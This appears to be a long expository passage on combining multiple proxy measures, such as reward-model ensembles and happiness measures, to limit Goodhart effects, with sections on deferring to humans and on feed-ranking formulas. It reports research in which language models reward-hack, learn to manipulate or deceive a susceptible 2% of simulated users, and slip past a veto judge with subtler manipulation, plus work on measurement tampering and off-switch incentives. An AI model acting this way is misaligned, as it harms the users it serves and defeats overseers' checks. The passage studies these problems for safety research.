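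The weak scores usually come from reward models. To train one, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer people prefer, and adjust the reward model until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. The target can be a much larger reward model, known as the "gold" model, or an exact check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. The optimizer either generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

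### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues used this setup to test the average, the minimum and the variance penalty. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, then trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on those labels. In one version they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time. The five reward models had the same training data and differed only in some random starting values and the order of the examples.

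The optimizer then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. With the reversed choices in the data, combining the five reward models improved the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with using one. As the number of answers grew, the gold score eventually began to fall under the average, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules prevented the fall only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

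These results are encouraging, but the experiment left out an important kind of error, consistent bias in the training labels. Apart from the random reversals, the reward models learned from the same gold model that later graded them. Human raters may consistently favor long or flattering answers, and five reward models trained on their choices would probably all learn that bias.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. The third task was summarizing articles accurately. A reward model normally starts as a language model that is pretrained, meaning it learns general patterns from a huge amount of text, and is then fine-tuned to score answers. The team pretrained five models from scratch in each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five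 times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

On ordinary examples, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones picked the summary people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged once the researchers used one of them to choose the best of 64 summaries. The model used for choosing gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from other models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Rescoring the summaries with models that shared the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overstatement as rescoring them with models that had different pretraining.

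Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point. Pretraining largely determines which features of a text a model can represent, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts how the model uses them, so reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers. Even the different pretraining runs were similar, using the same method and the same collection of text but different random samples and starting values.

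The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward models used to choose | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85.3% | not applicable |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Using reward models with different pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule for combining their scores. Taking the minimum score worked slightly better than averaging for the smallest reward models and slightly worse for the largest.

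Reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models produced a clear Goodhart effect. When the penalty for changing the language model's behavior was weak, the larger reward model gave a score of −1.78 to summaries produced by training against a single small reward model. Training against the average of five small models raised the score to −1.31 when the five had the same pretraining and to −0.82 when their pretraining differed. With a penalty ten times as strong, all three scores were about −0.4. Combining reward models reduced the damage under the weak penalty, but even the best score there was about twice as far below zero as the scores under the stronger penalty.

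The researchers also examined the trained models' outputs. About half of the assistant's replies had become lists, although people had shown no preference for lists in the human data, where they made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. The summaries trained for accuracy got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that says very little can't get much wrong. In each case, all five reward models gave these outputs high scores, so combining them didn't help. The training data contained few answers this extreme, and outside its range the reward models all extrapolated in the same direction. This is extremal Goodhart, and taking the minimum of the five scores wouldn't have stopped it either.

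The target in these experiments, a larger reward model, was itself only a better proxy. It was trained on the same human preferences as the small models, so the team also evaluated the results with a separate language model that had never seen those preferences. This second evaluation showed more reward hacking than the first. Researchers who test a happiness score against a similar questionnaire could be too easily reassured in the same way.

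The method used to raise a score also matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the most that any method could raise a score for a given change in a language model's behavior. In their tests on summarization and safety, picking the best of many answers came close to that limit, while three common training methods fell well short. For the same gain in score, then, training moves a model further from its familiar behavior than selection does, and the errors that reward models share tend to be worst when behavior is unfamiliar. But selection needed almost 10,000 answers per question to get near the limit for the largest changes in behavior.

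### Audits of whole panels

Recent audits have tested whether better reward models also make more independent errors. Afrin and Shihab took five reward models, which they call judges, and tried all 31 possible panels. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems. Each answer was either right or wrong, so the target was exact.

The final test used 120 held-out problems. The language model was so weak that only 44 of these had a right answer among the 32 answers. The average of all five judges selected a right answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 13. The single judge that had looked best on other problems selected a right answer for 9. A difference of one problem out of 120 means very little, and none of the more elaborate weighting rules clearly beat the plain average.

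Using five judges instead of one improved the selected answers only slightly. The share of problems where the selected answer was right rose by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058) over the average for the five judges used singly, or about three more problems in 120. Averaging the judges' scores reduced overstatement in the winning score much more clearly than it improved the winning answer, at least for one weak language model on one kind of problem.

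Math problems are also unusually easy to grade. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges from different model families out of the panels to stand in for the target. The two judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So where no exact check exists, the choice of stand-in can reverse the ranking, and happiness is surely closer to the open-ended prompts than to the math problems.

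*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine language models from seven model families, which voted on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be expected to be right about 94% of the time, but the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

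Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main questions, but they were wrong on 29 of those. Some of these questions are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, so a few of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

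*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined many more models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) independently found the same tendency.

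One possible reason is that good models no longer make the careless errors unique to each model, so most of their remaining errors are on misleading questions. If happiness measures behave the same way, improving each of them would reduce the total error but increase the proportion that is shared. Agreement among excellent measures would then be weaker evidence than it looks, and a designer who estimated the shared proportion from older, cruder versions would underestimate it.

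### Getting more from a single score

Some researchers have tried to use one score more carefully instead of adding others. The max-min method of Liu and colleagues, which trains for the worst target that fits the evidence, is the most thoroughly tested. They ran it five times in each of five simulated settings, with a different flaw in the proxy each time:

| Setting | What the proxy rewards | What the proxy misses |
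|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Vehicle speed | Time people spend commuting |
| Pandemic | Low infection and mild, steady restrictions | Political cost |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost of the patient's care | Dangerous blood sugar levels |
| Tomato garden | Plants that look watered | Whether they have had any water |
| Language model | A 70-million-parameter reward model's score | The score of a reward model with 8 billion parameters |

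In all five settings, the max-min method had a better worst-case return than the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is not very surprising, since Liu and colleagues trained their policies for exactly that test. Their policies' performance on the real target is more informative. It was about as good as that of policies from the earlier method, so the caution seems to have reduced performance only a little, if at all.

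In the traffic and pandemic experiments, the team also measured the finished policies' average performance over many possible targets, drawing 1,000 at random for each of several correlations with the proxy. The max-min policies had higher averages and less variation over a wide range of correlations, including some they had not been trained for.

A second version of the method assumes that the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and political cost, with unknown weights. It did best when the target had this form and used only features from the training. When the researchers added features that the training had left out, its worst-case return dropped, while the general version's hardly changed. A designer who listed health, friendship and income as the parts of a good life but forgot purpose would face the same problem. However, the second version's worst-case weights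 show which features a policy is neglecting, which could help the designer notice that something is wrong.

In the language-model setting, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on an ensemble of reward models, following Eisenstein and colleagues. That policy's true score was only slightly higher than the original model's, and its worst-case return was lower than that of the max-min policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two approaches could be used together, with a combined score as the proxy in the max-min method, which would then start from a higher correlation with the target.

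Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also work with one reward model. In a common type of training, the language model writes a group of answers to each question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and makes the others less likely. The worst mistakes happen when a bad answer lands on the wrong side of the average. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to move an answer to the other side:

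radius = |score − group average| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average features

Training then multiplies each answer's influence by 1 − ε/radius, where a larger ε means more caution. Suppose two answers both score 0.4 above the average. The first is fairly typical, at a distance of 1, so its radius is 0.4/1 = 0.4. The second is strange, at a distance of 4, so its radius is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If ε is 0.1, the typical answer keeps 75% of its influence and the strange one loses all of it.

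On two standard benchmarks, this method beat several alternatives in most settings, including an ensemble with a variance penalty. Ensembles apparently help in part by identifying fragile scores, which can be done with a single reward model and less computation. But a robust score can still be wrong. If a reward model gives flattery very high scores, a flattering answer that is otherwise typical has a large radius, and training continues to encourage it.

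### When the optimizer can change the judge

Reward models are in some ways a harsh test of combining measures. They all take the same text as input, so one change to the text affects all of them, whereas a mood rating and a pulse reading measure different things. A set of happiness measures might well hold up better than Eisenstein's five reward models did against ordinary optimization, which finds cases that the measures happen to score too high.

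In another way the test is much too gentle. An optimizer can change a person through daily flattery or, more drastically, through an electrode, and no experiment with fixed reward models can reproduce that.

Training on feedback from users comes a little closer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get good feedback from users simulated by other language models, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

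Such selective behavior would be hard to find in a company's statistics. With 2% of users susceptible, manipulation that raised each one's rating by four points would raise the average over all users by only 0.08. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Combining several measures would not help much if the company then averaged them over everyone, because the few people whose measures disagreed would barely change the average.

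The researchers also tried adding a second judge, a language model that could veto harmful conversations before they were used for training. This is a threshold rule, because a conversation has to please the user and get past the judge. The veto helped in some settings, but in others it backfired, and the trained models turned to subtler manipulation that the judge missed. Uesato and colleagues' agents similarly got past a tampering detector by learning to move the blocks a little at a time. A veto protects people only from manipulation that the judge can recognize, and training against it favors the kinds it can't.

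These users were programs following a description of a person, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real people would respond the same way. But it shows that good feedback from a susceptible minority can be enough to produce manipulation.

### Sensors that agree on something false

It would be useful to detect when several measures are all wrong together. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing methods of doing this. Each example describes a situation and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some desired outcome occurred.

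The trusted set of examples contains situations simple enough that the measurements are always right. The untrusted set is more varied and includes "fake positives", where every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur. A detector can use the measurements from both sets, but not the true outcomes in the untrusted set, which the researchers use only for grading. The grade is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

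| Situation | What the measurements check | Fake share of all-positive untrusted examples in training | Methods that beat the simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that may remove a diamond from a simulated vault | Three properties of the vault's contents | 20% | Four |
| A story about an AI with a profit target | Three inquiries by an auditor | 45% | Three |
| A text edited according to a list of conditions | Three features of the edited text | 9% | Two |
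| A short computer program | Whether it passes its tests | 11% | None |

The simplest approach is to train a detector on the trusted set and hope that it carries over. On the stories, some of these detectors did worse than chance, tending to rank fake successes above real ones. Researchers who calibrated a happiness score on ordinary days, when nobody was trying to influence it, would be relying on the same hope.

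A better method uses the cases where the measurements disagree. When two measurements indicate success and a third doesn't, someone may have tried to tamper with all three and failed. The method examines the internal activity of a language model trained to predict the measurements. It learns what separates these inconsistent examples from consistent ones in the trusted set, then looks for the same signs in examples where every measurement is positive. On the stories, it outperformed the other methods but did much worse than a detector trained on the truth. It also helped with the edited texts.

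Roger's method uses the disagreement between measurements in failed attempts to recognize the successful ones, in which the measurements agree. None of the combination rules uses disagreement this way. The minimum and the variance penalty only lower the score of an inconsistent example.

Roger and colleagues tested their detector on fixed examples, with nobody trying to get past it, and they name optimization against the detector as something for future research to test. They also suspect that their method failed on the computer programs partly because unsuccessful tampering leaves no strong evidence in those examples. Applied to happiness, the method would study days when someone's smile improved but their rating didn't, and look for the same traces on days when both improved. If an electrode raised every measure on the first attempt, there would be no days of the first kind to learn from.

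## Stopping to ask a human when the measures disagree

An average or a minimum always produces a score, however much the measures conflict. A more cautious system would act on the score only if the measures didn't conflict too much. It would calculate the spread of the standardized measures, such as the gap between the highest and the lowest, and defer when the spread exceeded a threshold, either by handing the decision to a human or by halting. Under this rule, the system would have called a doctor for the stroke patients who laughed without feeling amused, because their faces and their reports disagreed.

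### Where the rule comes from

Machine-learning researchers first used disagreement between programs to learn from fewer examples. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained several programs on the same examples, then asked for the right answer to the new example the programs disagreed on most. In two toy problems, error fell exponentially with the number of examples, much faster than with examples picked at random. Asking about these examples is useful because the answer will prove some of the programs wrong. The method gives no reason to check examples on which the programs agree, though they may all be wrong.

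Whether asking a human helps also depends on how accurate that person is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes an approach called "learning to defer", which penalizes a program for the mistakes the human makes on the cases it passes on, whereas older methods applied a fixed penalty for each case passed on. If a program is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, the program should make the diagnosis itself, despite its uncertainty. A rule that consults a human whenever the happiness measures differ by more than a set amount ignores the human's accuracy. If the system misjudges people's moods 30% of the time when their smiles and ratings conflict, asking a nurse who is wrong 20% of the time reduces errors, but asking one who is wrong 40% of the time increases them.

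*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that is similarly cautious about its own goal. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target, but forgets that it might meet lava. Her training world has no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior there. The robot therefore treats her reward as evidence of what she wants. It considers many rewards that would have worked about as well in training, and picks a route that does well even under the worst of them.

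In one version, the robot has two sensors that always agreed in training. It then encounters lava, which looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that takes its reward literally may drive into the lava, but the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognize. The same caution would make it avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

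*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) works out when a robot gains by asking. The robot can act, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let them allow or stop it. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that an outing is worth 2 to someone and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Acting is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow only a good outing, so asking is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, asking is worth 1.4 − 2.3*p*, which is less than acting once *p* is above 39%. The paper gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone who shouldn't have an off switch.

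A robot also gains nothing by asking if it is already certain of the answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is less than fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. A system that treated agreement among its measures as certainty would therefore have no reason to accept correction, even if all the measures were wrong.

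### Why agreement can't rule out shared error

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal shared error takes only a few steps. For each action *a*, the score on measure *j* is

score_*j*(*a*) = happiness(*a*) + error_*j*(*a*)

Take any function *h*(*a*) that averages zero over the available actions. Add it to the happiness of each action and subtract it from every error. The errors still average zero, and each score is now

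(happiness + *h*) + (error_*j* − *h*) = happiness + error_*j*

which is what it was before. Since no score has changed, nothing calculated from the scores can change either, including their spread and their correlations.

Suppose three measures read 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 after someone takes a pill. The person's happiness may be 3, with errors of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, or it may be 0, with errors of 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The proof doesn't imply that these explanations are equally likely, but anyone who prefers the first needs a reason from outside the scores.

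Close agreement can even be a bad sign. If *J* measures each have an error variance of *s*², and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the expected variance among the measures is

*s*²(1 − *r*)(*J* − 1)/*J*

The expected variance among the measures and the error variance of their average always add up to *s*², the error variance of a single measure. Four measures with *s* = 1 and independent errors have an expected variance of 0.75 among themselves, and their average has an error variance of 0.25. If the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.9, these figures become 0.075 and 0.925, so the measures agree much more closely but their average is much less accurate.

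*Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, found that 58% of the variance in error was common to all the simulators. Comparing two countries canceled the part that was constant across countries, but shared error equal to 21% of the original variance remained. Similarly, comparing two days in one person's life would remove a constant habit of exaggerating, but not the effect of a drug taken on only one of those days.

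If designers measure disagreement as a percentage, a system may stop asking a human simply because every score has risen. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every output can change whether they agree within a relative tolerance. Two happiness scores of 4 and 5 differ by 22% of their average. If a drug adds 4 to both, the new scores of 8 and 9 differ by only 12%. A system that asks a human whenever the difference is above 20% would stop asking because of the drug.

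An outside check, such as a friend's opinion, can provide the missing evidence, but an error in the check can be mistaken for an error the measures share. If all the measures read 3 and a friend's rating is 1, the measures may all be 2 too high, or the friend may have been in a bad mood. If the shared error and the friend's error are equally variable, the best estimate from the gap alone is that the measures are 1 too high and the friend's rating is 1 too low. If a second friend with independent errors also gives a rating of 1, the estimate of the shared error rises to 1.33.

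Logic can sometimes replace an outside check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two language models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Similarly, a questionnaire with both cheerful and gloomy items can catch people who agree with everything. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and they pass the check. A person on a euphoric drug who says yes to "cheerful" and no to "gloomy" would also pass.

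### How often the rule would ask

Happiness measures often disagree even without a Goodhart effect. If two standardized, normally distributed measures have a correlation of *r*, the gap between them has a variance of 2(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.3, about the average between reports and bodily measures in the laboratory studies, the gap exceeds 2 by chance about 9% of the time, compared with about 8 times in a million at a correlation of 0.9.

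A system that checked two measures with a correlation of 0.3 once an hour would raise one or two false alarms in a 16-hour day. Adding measures makes false alarms more common. With four measures, every pair correlated at 0.3, the highest and lowest are more than 2 apart about a third of the time, which would cause five false alarms a day. Some people tend to smile more when they feel worse. For someone whose smiles and feelings have a correlation of −0.7, even two measures would raise a false alarm 28% of the time.

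A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed manipulation. Suppose coaching raises someone's rating by 3 and leaves their pulse alone. If the correlation between the two measures is 0.3, a threshold of 2 catches the coaching 80% of the time. Raising the threshold to 3.05 cuts false alarms to 1% but catches the coaching only 48% of the time. If the correlation were 0.9, a threshold of 1.15 would also give 1% false alarms and would catch the coaching almost every time.

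If a drug raises both measures by 3, the gap between them doesn't change, so the chance of an alarm is still 9% with a correlation of 0.3 and 8 in a million with a correlation of 0.9. The more strongly correlated measures, which are better at exposing coaching, are therefore less likely to trigger a question about the drug.

### What gets past the rule

The rule also changes which actions benefit an optimizer. The three invented actions below each raise the average of two measures by 2. The measures have a correlation of 0.3, and the threshold is 2.

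| Action | Rise in rating | Rise in pulse measure | Chance that the rule stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a friend | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Coaching | 4 | 0 | 95% |
| Euphoric drug | 2 | 2 | 9% |

Suppose 60% of the optimizer's actions are visits, 30% are coaching and 10% are drugs. Among the actions that get past the rule, 74% are visits, 3% are coaching and 22% are drugs. That is an improvement overall because visits are more common. But suppose a halted action earns nothing, and training makes each kind of action more or less common in proportion to how often it gets through. After five rounds of training, 77% of the actions are drugs.

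Penalizing disagreement has a similar effect, because it also favors actions that move all the measures together. Some of these actions are real improvements. If the visit had raised both measures by 2, it would have gone ahead as often as the drug.

Designers could remove some of this pressure by giving a halted action whatever credit the human reviewer thinks it deserves. Visits would then lose no credit when the system stopped to ask. However, the reviewer's approval would become part of the score, so the optimizer would gain by influencing the reviewer.

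The rule is much more useful against an optimizer that hasn't yet found a common cause, because its early attempts are likely to be clumsy. If it makes three attempts that each raise one measure by 3, the chance that none sets off an alarm is under 1%. Someone who investigates the alarm may then discover the scheme before it works. In Roger and colleagues' datasets, failed tampering attempts also left mixed measurements, which helped expose some of the successful attempts. However, an optimizer that can practice on a simulated person can make its mistakes there unseen.

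### Tests of disagreement as a warning

None of the available tests uses happiness measures. The closest involve language models, and their results depend heavily on how similar the models are.

Gleave and Irving (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022) found that disagreement among reward models was a poor guide to their error. They made several reward models from one pretrained language model and had them judge which of two summaries people would prefer. They treated the predictions of another model, trained on much more data, as the truth so that they could measure error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three reward models and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test with real human preferences, training on the comparisons that most divided the reward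 models worked no better than training on random ones.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model. They note that a similar method helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and video-game tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried. Gleave and Irving also studied only summaries, where choosing examples at random may already work well.

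Disagreement can also be meaningless. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that two reward models can rank all the answers to a question identically and still score them differently, because preference data don't determine where zero is. The paper instead estimates how unfamiliar a comparison is to a single model, and sends the unfamiliar ones to a slower judge that reasons before it answers. Choosing comparisons this way was more accurate than sending the same number at random. On a set of difficult comparisons, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was right 78.9%.

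A second opinion is most valuable when a system is wrong but confident. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a method in which one language model answers a question and a second model measures how improbable the words of that answer are. On a broad multiple-choice test, the second model rated a wrong answer as less probable than a right one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. The second model didn't have to be much more capable than the first. On some general knowledge questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide.

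The later study by Gorbett and colleagues looked at the errors that a second opinion misses. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the first will reject 90% of the false claims that the second accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which is about what the study found, it will reject only 57% of them. Across 15 models, both members of a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

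Using models from different families barely helped. In one comparison of readings of the models' internal activity, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing happiness measures because they look different could likewise help less than designers expect. A very inaccurate measure can add less protection than a good one whose errors are slightly more correlated with those of the other measures.

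Unanimous models are wrong much more often on some tasks than on others. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three language models judged whether administrative texts concerned research. All three differed from the reference answer on 3.8% of the texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. The panel of four in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) did better. It was unanimous and wrong on none of 530 math problems and on 6 of 198 science questions, and two of those six turned out to be grading mistakes. In the other four, the models shared a mistaken convention or shortcut. Acting on unanimous answers would have been quite safe in that test, but nothing in it was optimized to make the models agree.

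### Who should answer

A breast screening study of 54,991 women shows what radiologists did when an AI system and a human disagreed. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram, and radiologists then discussed the suspicious ones and decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

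Multiplying these figures shows that the discussions led to cancer diagnoses in about 1.0% of the women flagged only by the AI and 0.5% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The reviewers were therefore more skeptical of the AI-only flags, even though these led to a diagnosis more often. Some of the women they didn't recall may also have had cancer, which only later follow-up could show.

The study also shows the value of a different kind of reader. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* compares women flagged by two radiologists with women flagged by one radiologist and the AI. The reviewers recalled 57.2% of the first group and 38.6% of the second, but only 2.5% of the women recalled from the first group had cancer, compared with 25% from the second. When the AI disagreed with two radiologists, there was usually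 good reason to doubt that the woman had cancer.

An optimizer may have altered the judgment of the person being measured, who seems the obvious one to ask because nobody else feels what they feel. Someone on a euphoric drug might approve of it regardless of its effects on them. In the example of the outing, if the person always says yes, asking is worth 0.5, the same as not asking. The German patient's request for a higher voltage is a harder case because he made it after the euphoria had passed, so it deserved more weight than a request made at 4 volts.

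A friend, a relative or a doctor can judge how someone feels without relying on the affected brain, but knows less about the person's life. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes choosing the expert who is best at distinguishing between the answers that remain plausible. A nurse may be the best person to ask whether a quiet resident is contented or sedated, while the resident's daughter may be better at telling whether a smile is happy or polite.

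Having many possible reviewers can worsen the system's own predictions. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen when a program must learn which of several experts to trust, a problem that doesn't arise in the same way with a single expert. Letting the system pick its reviewer is also risky if it is rewarded for approval, because it will tend to pick whoever approves most often.

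People could instead decide some things in advance, while their judgment is unaffected. Before a stimulator is switched on, a patient could agree to a maximum voltage and name a relative who has to approve any increase. This protects the patient from a request made while euphoric. But the agreement can't cover effects nobody foresaw, and it can hold people to wishes they have good reason to change. One compromise would be to let the patient revise the agreement only after some days at the original setting.

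Any reviewer can also tire of alarms. Suppose 10 moments in 10,000 involve coaching that raises one measure by 3. If the correlation between measures is 0.3 and the alarm threshold is 2, the reviewer gets about 8 real alarms and 909 false ones. A reviewer who approved every flagged moment without looking would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss all the coaching. Researchers have begun to design for reviewers whose performance changes, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), but an optimizer could also tire a reviewer on purpose by causing harmless disagreements.

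If the reviewer's time is limited, the designer should probably raise the threshold for asking and spend some of the time saved on cases where the measures agree. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) treats disagreement between two language models as a useful way to choose cases for review, but doesn't treat agreement as enough to close a case. Random checks are one of the few ways to find a drug that raises every measure of happiness. If the system uses such a drug on one day in a hundred, a reviewer who examines 100 random days has a 63% chance of examining at least one of those days, and still has to recognize what is wrong.

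## Deployed products that mix engagement, ratings and surveys

Social media feeds and chatbots are the largest working systems that optimize several signals about people at once, although few of those signals were designed to measure happiness. A feed has to rank thousands of posts each time someone opens the app, so when its signals disagree, it uses a formula rather than human review.

### How a feed turns signals into a score

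For each post, a model predicts how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(good survey answer) + …

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its weights, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27. X, as Twitter is now called, has since published new weights. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. These weights apply to predictions, not to counts of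 past actions, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reader will report a post lowers its score as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

Suppose a feed can show either a friend's holiday photo or an angry political post. The reader has a 20% chance of liking the photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, compared with a 4% chance of liking the political post and a 3% chance of replying to it. If asked, the reader would have a 60% chance of saying the photo was worth their time and a 30% chance of saying so about the political post.

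| Weights | Photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Like 0.5, reply 5, survey 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Like 0.5, reply 27, survey 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

If a reply has a weight of 5, adding the survey puts the photo first. If a reply has a weight of 27, the survey needs a weight of more than 1.5 to put the photo first. The effect of a platform's surveys is therefore hard to judge without knowing the other weights, which Narayanan says platforms change often.

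### Adding surveys to engagement

Clicks and viewing time mostly reflect wanting, so surveys are an obvious addition. Most people never see one, so platforms train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. One platform reported that predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, so they explained about 4% of the variation in real answers.

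The predictions may also share errors with the engagement signals they are supposed to correct. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well people would say a short video matches their interests. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions. Those predictions may be similar for someone who watches car crashes in horror and someone who enjoys them, so the survey model could also confuse the two.

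In a test with more than 10 million users, Meta found that adding the survey model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. A test this large is strong evidence about ratings and engagement, but Meta's published results don't include well-being, and a video can match someone's interests without making them happier. Pinterest has also used survey answers to train its ranking models, according to its engineers Kapil, Giemza and colleagues.

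The choice of survey question can bring engagement back into the measure. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions on a large social media platform. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. The researchers preferred the third because it best predicted whether people returned the next day. Its answers correlated with those to the other two at 0.63 and 0.58, so it wasn't measuring something entirely different. But it asks people directly about wanting. A company that chooses questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to reject those whose answers diverge from engagement, even though they might be the most informative about happiness.

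Small changes in wording matter too. Staff at the workshop had found that people gave very different answers when asked whether they liked a post and when asked whether it was good for the world. They also had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding."

### What happened to satisfaction and well-being

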